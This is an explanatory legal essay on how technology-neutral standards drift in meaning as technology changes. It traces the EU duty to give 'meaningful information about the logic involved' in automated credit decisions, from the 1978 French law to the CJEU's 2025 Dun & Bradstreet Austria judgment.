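# How technology-neutral legal standards change in meaning as AI becomes more capable

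## What a technology-neutral standard is and how its effect can change

A technology-neutral standard is a legal requirement that describes a purpose or an effect without naming a technology. Examples include the duty to take reasonable care and the duty in EU data protection law to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legislatures write this way because they expect technology to change faster than statutes. EU technology law has followed this approach since the late 1990s, first in telecommunications and later in data protection and artificial intelligence (AI).

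The wording of a technology-neutral standard can stay the same while the conduct it requires changes. In 1980, a bank that had to explain why it refused a loan could show the customer a scoresheet with their points. A bank that relies on a modern AI model has no such sheet, and the same duty may now require it to do more, less, or something different. Drift is the general term for a change in what an unamended legal text requires in practice.

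### Rules, standards and neutral wording

A rule fixes the test in advance. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which a driver breaks by going faster, even on an empty road. A standard uses a broad term that someone has to apply later. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), gave the duty of due care in negligence law as the most famous example. "Stop, look and listen" is a fair summary of due care at a road crossing, but elsewhere it may be inadequate or useless, and people may learn what they should have done only from a court, after the accident.

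In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. This exposes standards to technological change, because the court or regulator may be dealing with machines the legislature never saw.

Whether a law is technology-neutral is separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, shows this with car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes names a technology. A law that requires every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road names none and treats all braking systems alike, but it is still a rule because a fixed number determines whether a car complies. A bare duty to build safe cars would be both neutral and a standard.

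Lawmakers choose technology-neutral wording partly to prevent evasion. A firm could escape a law about computer files, for example, by keeping card indexes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses this in Recital 15, one of the opening passages that explain its aims. To avoid a serious risk of circumvention, protection "should be technologically neutral and should not depend on the techniques used" (GDPR.eu, *Recital 15 Technology neutrality*). Bennett Moses finds that supporters of technology neutrality also want the law to treat equivalent technologies equally and to keep working as technology evolves. But such wording makes the law less certain. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the trade-off: the text should be abstract enough to last but concrete enough for people to know how it applies to them.

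Critics dispute whether neutral drafting makes laws last as long as its supporters expect; Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, calls it often self-defeating. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that a law that names no technology still rests on an image of a particular one, and that new technology reveals that image. The drafters of a duty to explain automated decisions had some machine in mind and chose words that made sense for it.

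### Open texture

The standard account of how general words apply to unforeseen cases comes from a 1958 debate in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case but lack others. Logic cannot decide these cases, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

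In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* Hart called this feature of language "open texture" and traced it to two human limits. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want done in the cases they did not imagine. For example, the legislature that banned vehicles preferred quiet to motor traffic, but it never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in electric toy cars. Its aim is undecided on that point, and whoever decides the case has to complete it. Hart added that even a very loose standard has some clear cases. A price high enough to hold the public to ransom is not a "fair rate" under any reading.

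Lon Fuller, on the other side of the debate, denied that words settle even the core. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts the counterexample Fuller offered to show that a rule's language alone could never determine an outcome. Some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. If Fuller was right, even applications that look automatic depend on a view of what the rule is for.

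Bennett Moses points out that the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used "open texture" before Hart, meant something stronger by it, which may be more important for technology. A careful drafter can shrink Hart's penumbra by listing bicycles and roller skates, but cannot list things nobody has conceived of. The word "mother" is an example. The woman who bore a child had always been its genetic parent too, so the word had a very firm core. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child, and a custody rule that said only "mother" became ambiguous at its core, though its wording had not changed.

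### Three forms of drift

Open texture explains why an old text can yield new results, but it is a theory about words and single cases. In *Drift and conversion*, the political scientists Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) study the same thing in institutions and distinguish two processes. In policy drift, political actors hold a policy in place while changing circumstances alter its effects. Their example is the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. In conversion, political actors redirect an existing policy to purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 against business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade.

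Policy drift can affect a legal duty in two ways. Changed circumstances may alter what the duty requires someone to do, or only what the other party gains from it. With the minimum wage, for example, the employer still pays the exact sum set by statute, but that sum buys less. Conversion also needs a broader definition, because a court can change a statute's test without meaning to redirect the statute to a new purpose, and often does so to preserve the original one. Counting this broader conversion, drift takes three forms, and Bennett Moses gives an example of each.

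In a *shift of application*, the text and the legal test stay the same, but new technology changes the result. For example, some American states let farmers recover for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Once barbed wire made fencing cheap, farmers could meet that condition across large tracts of land.

In a *reinterpretation*, a court or regulator reads the same text as setting a different test. For example, an exception to the ban on hearsay evidence admitted a business record only if it was the original or first permanent copy. Many courts changed that requirement when companies began to offer as evidence computer printouts made for the trial.

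In a *loss of function*, people still formally meet a legal duty, but the duty no longer serves the legislature's purpose. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant copying onto digital tape, but the Act brought them nothing for the large volume of copying that moved to the internet.

These can overlap. The fencing statutes existed to keep the range open for cattle, so barbed wire changed who won in court and also defeated the purpose of the law. The copying statute was drafted narrowly, and neutral drafting aims to prevent that kind of failure. One question for AI law is whether broad wording can lose its function too.

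Loss of function is only one of the reasons people call a law "obsolete". *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works that use the term and sorts their cases into four groups. In one group, people have become less likely to obey the rule, as with copyright and large-scale copying online. In another, the rule has lost its purpose, and in a third, its operation has become harmful. In the remaining group, which corresponds to loss of function, the link between the means the lawmaker chose and the intended effect has weakened. Salvador's example is a case in which the US Secret Service seized a computer that ran an electronic bulletin board, then read and deleted e-mails stored on it. The court found no breach of the wiretapping laws because the messages were in storage and not in transfer, so the people whose e-mails were read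 had lost a protection that the same laws gave to telephone calls.

### A test for drift

A simple way to test whether a law's effect has changed is to compare what the other side must hand over when the same request is made under the same text at two dates. "Must" here means what a court or regulator would order at that date or, where there is no ruling, what a competent lawyer would advise.

Suppose a statute entitles a refused borrower to an explanation of how an automated system reached its decision, and lawyers take this to mean the factors and their weights. At first the lender uses a scorecard, which adds or subtracts fixed points for each fact about a person, and the borrower receives one page. Later the lender uses a model with several million weights. This is a shift of application, because the legal test is the same but applying it now produces either an unreadable file or an argument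 about what to send instead.

At the second date, a court might order the lender to explain in plain language how it used the borrower's data. Either the new technology has changed the result or the court has changed the test. We can tell which by considering what the same court would order from a lender that had kept its old scorecard. If that lender would also have to write more than it used to, the court has reinterpreted the standard. If the page it used to write would still be enough, the difference comes from the new technology.

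Comparing documents can fail to show that a duty has lost its function, since the borrower may get a page at both dates. So the test has to include what the recipient can do with the page. With the first page, a borrower could check the addition and notice that the lender had recorded the wrong income. If the second page lists "payment behaviour" and "account history" as the main factors, and nobody could use it to find an error, the duty has lost its function, even though the lender has a letter on file to prove compliance.

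The test is usually weakest at the earlier date. Courts may not have ruled on the text for decades, leaving only commentary, guidance and customary practice as evidence. Bennett Moses treats legal uncertainty as a scale that depends on how far lawyers agree, and an accurate answer for an early date is often a range.

A lawyer may object that the law itself never changes, because on a traditional view a court that interprets a statute discovers what it always meant, and only our knowledge of it changes. Hart dismissed this view, repeating the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's phrase for it, a "childish fiction". Bennett Moses's distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy allows a more respectable version. A person can believe that a legal question has one correct answer and still not know which it is. An editorial by the Dutch legal scholar Ronald Leenes describes a case in which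 the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether a provision written to protect property covered electricity. The court reasoned that the provision's purpose was to protect an owner's assets, and that electricity was an asset because it has a value and people can control, transfer and accumulate it. This decision can be read either as a discovery that the provision had covered electricity since its enactment or as a choice the judges made.

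The test gives the same result for both readers. An owner of electricity could count on the provision only after the ruling. The test works the same way for a borrower's request, because what people could actually obtain at each date is a matter of record, whether or not one believes the law already contained the answer. The two views differ about the past. If the court merely found the meaning, everyone who gave less in earlier years was breaking the law, and some of them may owe compensation. That matters a great deal to the parties, but the comparison does not depend on it. In a shift of application or a loss of function, there may be no ruling to argue about.

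### Why systems are opaque

The technological change that matters for duties to explain is in opacity, the degree to which people cannot tell how a system reached a result. Opacity has three sources. The first is secrecy, where the lender knows how its system works but will not say, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the score. The second is lack of expertise, where the information is available but the recipient cannot read a formula or code. The third is technical complexity, where the system is too large or tangled for anyone to follow, including its developers.

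A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and an expert or a plainer letter can make up for a reader's lack of training. Neither remedy is enough against complexity, because the lender's files may contain no intelligible account to disclose or translate. In that case someone would have to write one, and it might be wrong. A duty drafted with secrecy in mind can therefore apply in full to a complex system and achieve very little.

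Automated decision systems have generally become more complex. With a scorecard, a clerk could recompute the result by hand, so the main obstacle to checking it was secrecy. In the machine-learned models that came next, a program rather than a developer sets the weights, adjusting them until the predictions fit a large set of past cases, and the effect of one fact on the result can depend on many others. The newest systems are language-model agents. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and an agent is a language model that uses tools, such as search engines and databases, to carry out a task in many steps. An agent that handles loan applications might read bank statements, look up an employer, write itself notes and then recommend a refusal. It might take different steps if run again.

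The scorecard was the procedure the machine followed, the reason for the refusal and an explanation the customer could understand, so a drafter did not need to say which of these the law required. With an agent, the three have separated, much as the meanings of "mother" did. The lender could hand over the model's weights, the instructions it gave the agent, the log of the agent's steps or the reasons the agent wrote down, but none of these clearly takes the scorecard's place.

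## The duty to explain the "logic involved", 1978 to 2018

In European law, the duty to explain automated decisions began in France. Article 3 of the French data protection act of January 1978 entitled people "to know and to dispute the data and logic used in automatic processing" when someone held the results against them. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes this English translation. The word translated as "logic" is *raisonnements* in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), which is closer to "lines of reasoning".

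As worded, Article 3 applied even when a person made the final decision, as long as the machine's results were used against someone. It contained no exception for trade secrets. Later articles required the organisation to hand over its data in plain language and, if the person disputed a fact, usually to prove that the record was right. Article 2 barred courts from basing a judgment about human conduct on an automated profile, and barred public bodies and companies from basing such a decision on a profile alone.

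### What a scorecard can explain

A scorecard shows how much an applicant could learn from such a duty. A lender might start every applicant at 600 points and accept anyone who ends with at least 560. One applicant loses 55 points for a short credit history and 65 for a missed payment. Her score is 600 − 55 − 65 = 480, so the lender refuses her.

The list of deductions fully explains the refusal because nothing else entered the score, and anyone who has the list can recompute it. If the missed payment was someone else's, she can point that out. She can also work out what would have changed the result. Clearing the missed payment would restore 65 points and bring her to 545, which is still a refusal. A longer credit history alone would bring her to 535, so she needs both.

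A shorter explanation can easily hide this. Suppose the lender names only the largest deduction, the missed payment. That is a true reason for the refusal, but if she clears the payment and reapplies, her score will be 545 and the lender will refuse her again.

The list does not show why a missed payment lowers the score by 65 points rather than 30. The lender based that number on its records of how earlier borrowers with missed payments behaved. A customer would need to see some of those records to dispute the deduction itself, and not just the missed payment behind it. One question in the German litigation described below was whether customers may see them.

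### "Knowledge of the logic involved"

According to Bygrave, fewer than a handful of countries, including Portugal and Spain, copied the French provisions before 1995. That year, the EU adopted Directive 95/46/EC, which required every member state to pass data protection laws along common lines.

Article 12(a) of the Directive gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved" in the automatic processing of their data, "at least" for the automated decisions described in Article 15. Article 15 gave people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that rested solely on automated processing, evaluated something personal such as creditworthiness, and had legal or otherwise significant effects. A company could still make such a decision in connection with a contract if it granted the customer's request or protected the customer's interests, for example by letting them put their point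 of view.

The Directive extended the French idea across the EU, but in a weaker form. The right to dispute the reasoning became a chance to put one's point of view, and the duty to explain was guaranteed only for fully automated decisions. Recital 41 allowed trade secrets and intellectual property to limit the right to an explanation, though a company could not use them to refuse all information. These differences are ordinary lawmaking, not drift, because the legislature chose new words. Drift could begin only once "logic involved" was in force and the technology it applied to changed.

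In drafting papers that Bygrave quotes, the European Commission worried in 1990 that powerful institutions would decide about people on the basis of their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so staff might defer to it. In its example, credit scoring, a lender could approve loans automatically, but when the score was too low it should delay its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The most advanced technology that the Commission mentioned there was the expert system, a program that applies rules written by human specialists. "Logic" is a natural word for such rules, which a person can read.

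Bygrave also inferred from Article 12(a) that an organisation must understand the logic itself, because otherwise it could not explain it to people. It therefore has to document at least which categories of data it uses and what role they play. On this reading, a bank that cannot follow its own model fails to meet the requirement even if no customer has asked for an explanation. Bygrave listed artificial neural networks, an early kind of machine-learned model, among the tools that were making profiling more powerful, so he was not thinking only of simple programs.

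National authorities generally asked for less. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) reviews how member states applied the Directive. In France and the United Kingdom, organisations had to name the factors they considered but did not have to reveal the exact weight of each. Austrian decisions varied. In 2007 the Austrian Data Protection Commission remarked that the duty could cover both the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets, so that the person could understand how the decision was made. In another case it found no individual automated decision, because the criteria described a group of people and not the applicant.

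After more than twenty years, European courts had barely tested the phrase "logic involved". The refused applicant with 480 points might have obtained the whole list of deductions in Vienna, if the lender had no trade secret to protect, but perhaps only the two factors in London, without the 55 and 65 points deducted for them. The test for drift therefore starts from a range of possible answers at the earlier date, and that range was already wide when the lender used a scorecard.

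### The 2014 SCHUFA ruling

The most influential national ruling came from Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice decided a claim against SCHUFA, the largest German credit bureau, on 28 January 2014 (case VI ZR 156/13). *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release from Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz), reports that a woman's car finance had at first fallen through because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her. SCHUFA later sent her a credit report and an overview of the data used to calculate her score, but she also wanted to know how it had arrived at the score.

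The court held that SCHUFA had to disclose which personal data it stored, in particular data relevant to credit, and which of those data it had used to calculate the score. SCHUFA did not have to disclose the weight of each item or the comparison groups. A SCHUFA score estimates how likely people who resemble the applicant are to pay their debts, so the comparison groups correspond to the lender's records of earlier borrowers in the scorecard example.

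The court reasoned that the German legislature had meant to protect the trade secrets of credit bureaus, above all the scoring formula. In a passage quoted in the banking journal Kreditwesen, it explained that a bureau usually has an interest in secrecy when its method predicts well enough to be commercially valuable. Under that test, the case for secrecy gets stronger as the formula gets better at predicting. Wachter and colleagues report that German commentators also justified secrecy on the ground that people who know the weights could manipulate the system.

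Under this ruling, the applicant in the example would learn that the bureau had recorded a short credit history and a missed payment. She could catch a false entry, like the one that had cost the claimant her car finance. But she could not find out that clearing the missed payment would still leave her 15 points short. Jörg Klingbeil, the commissioner who issued the press release, objected that people can exercise their right to control their data only if they know both what others store about them and how others evaluate them.

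The ruling left the meaning of "logic involved" open. Germany's version of Article 12(a) gave people a right to learn the "logical structure" of automated processing, but only for automated decisions. The court found that SCHUFA's score had only helped prepare a decision that a person then made, so it did not decide how much of the logical structure a company must reveal. It ruled instead on the general right of access to data and scores.

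In practice, credit bureaus relied on the ruling more broadly. The drafters of a later bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, complained that bureaus cited it when they withheld weights and comparison groups. In its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the LG Bayreuth, a regional court, noted that the credit bureau before it still kept its algorithms and weights secret, even from people who asked under the GDPR. SCHUFA had a formula it could have printed, so the secrecy was not due to complexity.

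### What the GDPR added

The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018. Wachter and colleagues trace the right to an explanation through the drafts of the regulation. The Commission's 2012 proposal did not include one. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed a binding right to "human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". The Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved the explanation out of the binding text and into a recital in its 2014 draft, and the final regulation of 2016 kept it there.

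Three articles of the GDPR contain the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require a controller, the body that decides how personal data are used, to give people this information without being asked, either when it collects their data or soon after it obtains them from someone else. Article 15(1)(h) requires it to give the information on request. All three also cover "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing, and the duty again applies "at least" to the automated decisions covered by Article 22.

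Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When the basis for such a decision is a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to "contest the decision". Recital 71 lists almost the same safeguards and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A right to an explanation appears nowhere else in the regulation.

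The GDPR added the word "meaningful" to the Directive's wording, along with a duty to provide the information without being asked and a right to contest the decision. France already had a similar right to contest in 1978. The GDPR kept the word "logic", which dates from the age of expert systems. Recital 63 repeated the earlier compromise on secrecy, under which trade secrets can limit what people are told but cannot justify refusing them all information.

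### The dispute over single decisions

In 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that it would create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. Wachter and colleagues replied that it would not. Both sides agreed that a lender had to provide some information about its algorithm's logic, but they disagreed about whether a refused applicant had a right to know why the lender had refused her in particular.

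Wachter and colleagues distinguish an explanation of how a system works in general, such as its criteria or decision tree, from an explanation of a specific decision, such as the weight each feature had in one person's case. They point out that before a decision exists, a controller can explain only the system. They then examine each part of the GDPR that might contain a right to the second kind of explanation.

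Article 22(3) of the GDPR does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but is not itself a rule. The drafting history suggests that legislators deliberately left the explanation out of Article 22(3). Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller collects the data, usually before it has made any decision, so the information they require can only be about how the system works, not about a particular decision.

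Article 15 is harder for Wachter and colleagues, because a person can make a request at any time, including after a refusal. They concede that the wording alone does not settle the matter. They argue that the same phrase should mean the same thing in all three articles, that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and that the legislature used quite different words in Recital 71 when it meant a single decision. They also point to German law under the Directive, which gave people a separate right to the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, in the same section as the right to the "logical structure". They argue that this separate right would have been unnecessary if knowledge of the logic had already included those reasons.

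The drafting history is good evidence against a freestanding right to an explanation. The argument from national practice is weaker. When British and German lawyers said that a company could withhold the weights, they usually cited trade secrets, but a trade secret exception is needed only for information that the duty would otherwise cover. The Austrian commission's remark fits this reading, since it treated the weights as part of the logic and secrecy as a possible ground for withholding them. National practice therefore shows that companies could often keep this information secret, but it is weak evidence of what "logic" means.

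Two replies appeared later in 2017. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles start from the word "meaningful". They argue that the information has to mean something to the person who receives it, usually not an engineer, and has to be good enough for that person to use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also reject the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, a full explanation of the system, together with the applicant's data, also explains her result.

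Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reach a similar result in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* by reading Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22 and Recital 71. By "legibility" they mean that people can understand both the data and the method, which takes more than disclosure. They propose that controllers test for legibility by examining how an algorithm is built and how they use it in practice.

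The two sides hardly differ on a scorecard. A lender that publishes its table of points has explained only the system, yet our applicant can look up her two deductions and work out her score of 480. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can in principle predict the reasons for a specific decision when the model is simple and the company fully discloses it. The disagreement matters in practice only when the model is too large for people to do this. The lender can then give a true general description of the system that still leaves the applicant with no idea why the lender refused her.

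The reply by Selbst and Powles also becomes harder to apply at that point. A complete account of a large model may determine her result, but she cannot do the calculation, and their premise fails for systems that can give different answers to the same input. Their argument from the word "meaningful" holds up better because it depends on what the applicant needs, not on how the machine works. If she has a right to contest the refusal, she needs something specific to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU took a view closer to theirs, holding that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to the person's data.

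### The regulators' guidelines

National data protection authorities had to give advice before any court had answered the question. They did so through the Article 29 Working Party, their joint advisory body at EU level, in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018).

The authorities told controllers to find simple ways of explaining the rationale behind a decision or the criteria they had relied on. Controllers did not have to give a complex account of their algorithms or disclose them in full, but they had to tell the person enough to understand the reasons for the decision. The authorities added that complexity was no excuse for failing to inform people.

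The authorities were more cautious about access requests. They read Article 15(1)(h) as concerning the envisaged consequences of the processing, not as a right to an explanation of a particular decision, which is close to the position of Wachter and colleagues. They said the controller should give general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", and that this should help the person challenge the decision. Yet they also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how and on what basis the controller made it. Aggregate weights will often not give people that understanding, and the guidelines do not resolve the tension.

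Their worked example was a refused loan. A lender that relies on a credit score has to be able to explain it, even if a credit bureau calculated it. The lender should tell the customer the main characteristics it considered, where it got the information and why the information was relevant. The information might include answers on the application form, earlier arrears and public records of insolvency. The lender should also say that it regularly tests its scoring methods for fairness and accuracy, and tell the customer whom to contact to have the decision reconsidered.

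A lender following this example could tell the applicant with 480 points that it had considered her payment record and the length of her credit history, without mentioning the 55 and 65 points. She would then not learn that clearing the missed payment would raise her score only to 545.

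## The 2025 EU judgment on "meaningful information"

The regulators' guidelines did not bind the courts. In Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled on how much a company has to explain. The case arose from a dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract.

### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer called CK in the court papers, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

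In October 2019 the Austrian Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had breached the GDPR. The agency had told CK a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the court had not specified what the agency still had to disclose. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City Council of Vienna turned her down because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing since the ruling.

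CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed a contradiction. The information she had received showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The Vienna court reasoned that a right to an explanation is useless if a company can send an incorrect one and nobody can tell. It appointed an expert to work out what CK needed, and the expert's minimum, as the CJEU summarises it, was:

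- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (if, say, everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points)

So that CK could check the answer, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to the Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised, so CK could check her own score only by reading other people's credit files (Richard de la Tour, 2024, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

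### From "logic" to "procedure and principles"

The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR requires all this. The CJEU interprets a provision by its wording, context and purpose, and it considered them in that order.

The GDPR is equally authentic in every official EU language, so the CJEU compared the different versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words for "meaningful" are closer to "useful", the Romanian word means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish words stress importance. The English word and the German *aussagekräftig* can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. The information a company sends a customer must therefore be both understandable and non-trivial.

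The court found "logic" general enough to cover many "logics". The Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the court used both to define the phrase. It interpreted the phrase to cover all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a company automatically uses personal data to reach a specific result.

This affects how the duty applies as technology changes. A statistical model has no readable rules like those of an expert system, so its owner might have argued that there was no logic to disclose. That argument is much harder to make about a "procedure", because any system that turns data into a score follows one.

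As context for the phrase "meaningful information", the court noted that Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to give everything a person can request under Article 15 in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. It also read Articles 13, 14 and 15 as a whole. Wachter and colleagues had done the same and concluded that the phrase covers only a general description of the system, but the court did not reach that conclusion. It also did not explain what a company should say about a specific result before there is one.

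The CJEU went further in interpreting the purpose of the right of access than in interpreting its wording. In general, the right lets people check that data about them are correct and that companies process the data lawfully. For fully automated decisions, the court held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), such as the right to contest the decision. People cannot fully use those rights if they do not understand the reasons for a decision, so the court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced in the person's case.

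That is largely the argument Selbst and Powles had made from the word "meaningful", and Richard de la Tour cited them when he proposed reading the phrase "functionally", according to what the person needs the information for. The CJEU avoided the objection that Recital 71 is not binding by using it to interpret Article 15(1)(h), which is binding. It did not discuss the drafting history, which remains the best argument against its reading. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), an article about the AI Act, still called the existence of a true right to explanation in the GDPR "contested".

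The court summarized the duty as explaining the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" covers CK's complaint. If the agency told her about an equal weighting that produced a good score, but the operator received a bad score, the agency must explain how it arrived at the bad score and why the two differ.

### Why a formula does not suffice

The Vienna court had asked, in substance, whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation. The CJEU used that word when summarizing the question but not in its answer. It held that a company does not meet the duty merely by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. CK needs an explanation she can understand in order to challenge the decision.

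From the same premise, the expert had reached the opposite view, that CK could understand her profile, and so contest it, only if she had the formula and the way the agency valued each item. Richard de la Tour replied that the GDPR does not oblige a company to disclose material that only people with technical expertise can understand. The company may volunteer such material if it adds an explanation that the person can follow.

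Both he and the court repeated the regulators' point that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain. So the more complex the system, the less reason there is to disclose its formula, but the duty to explain the result stays the same. The court did not consider the technical question of whether anyone can explain a large machine-learned model both briefly and accurately.

The court's objection hardly matters for a scorecard. The scoresheet of the applicant with 480 points is a formula and a record of every step, but it is only a few lines long and she can read it. A lender could still send it, perhaps with a sentence about the pass mark of 560.

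The CJEU suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. One advantage is that the company doesn't have to reveal its formula. Our applicant could learn, for example, that the lender would have accepted her with no missed payment and a longer credit history.

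How useful such an explanation is depends on which changes the company chooses to report. A lender that varied one fact at a time could truthfully tell the same applicant that no single change would have made a difference, which would be of little use to her. If CK's score depended on her date of birth, address and sex, the agency could tell her that it would have accepted an older woman in another district. She could not easily change any of those facts, but the explanation might still help her contest the decision, because she could argue that a credit agency should not count them against her.

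The suggestion is also only an option for the national court. Richard de la Tour had proposed a firmer requirement that the explanation describe the method, the criteria and "their weighting", so that the person understands what information the company used and how the company weighed it. The CJEU did not mention weights. In the provisional English text of the judgment, one paragraph requires only that people can understand which of their data the company used, which the German court had already granted in 2014. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but its version fits the rest of the judgment better, since a list of data would not explain any procedure.

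Richard de la Tour and the judges also treated verification of the explanation differently. He wanted the information to be complete enough for people to verify it, and to see an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He did not think people should normally receive others' data, though anonymised examples might help. The CJEU left verification of the explanation out of its answer. It said CK can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, which also covers the credit profile the operator received. But the agency could use accurate data and still misdescribe its formula, which is what the Vienna court suspected.

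### Trade secrets

Austrian law gave companies a strong defence against requests like CK's. Under the national data protection act, people generally had no right of access when this would compromise a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Richard de la Tour said that the Austrian Supreme Court and most Austrian legal writers regarded a profiling algorithm as a trade secret.

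The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a provision of this kind. Data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against the interests of companies and third parties, but a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that claims secrecy must therefore give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of the information the person may see.

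Richard de la Tour preferred to balance the right of access against trade secrets, because the GDPR itself refers to the rights of others. He also considered a simpler rule, more favourable to CK, under which access wins whenever the two conflict. A recital of the EU directive on trade secrets suggests such a rule, since it provides that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data. He expected few conflicts in any case, because an explanation in plain language will rarely reveal a secret if companies do not have to disclose algorithms.

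The Vienna court had pointed out that if only the judge sees the formula, CK still lacks the details and may be unable to contest the decision herself. The CJEU answered that the judge can pass on all or part of the information, as far as the person needs it for an effective legal remedy. Even when the judge passes on nothing, CK gains something, because somebody outside the agency can now compare its explanation with its formula.

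### What CK could demand in 2014 and in 2025

Suppose CK had made her request in Germany just after the 2014 SCHUFA ruling. The table compares what she could have obtained then with what she can demand now.

| CK's request | Germany, 2014 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Which data went into the score | Yes | Yes |
| How those data led to her result | No | Yes, in plain language |
| The weight of each item | No | Undecided; Richard de la Tour would include it |
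| How different data would have changed the result | No | Possibly, if the national court chooses this form |
| The formula | No, as a trade secret | Not required as an explanation, but an authority or court may inspect it |

By the test for drift, the difference is a reinterpretation rather than a shift of application, because new technology does not explain it. The judgment does not fully describe the agency's system, but the expert's list of factors, values and intervals fits something very like a scorecard. A court applying the 2025 judgment to an old-fashioned scoresheet would also order more disclosure than the German court did.

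However, some of the change is not drift, because the GDPR replaced the Directive between the two dates and changed the wording. The German court had also treated the score as mere preparation for a human decision, and the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment removed that obstacle for many credit scores. A fairer comparison starts in 2018, when the present text took effect. Under the regulators' guidelines of that year, an access request gave people general information and aggregate weights, but not an explanation of a particular decision. The CJEU now reads the same text as requiring an explanation of the result.

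The size of the change also depends on the country. The Austrian commission had already mentioned weights in a 2007 remark. Compared with that remark, CK gained a more reliable way to overcome the claim of secrecy, but not a clear right to the weights.

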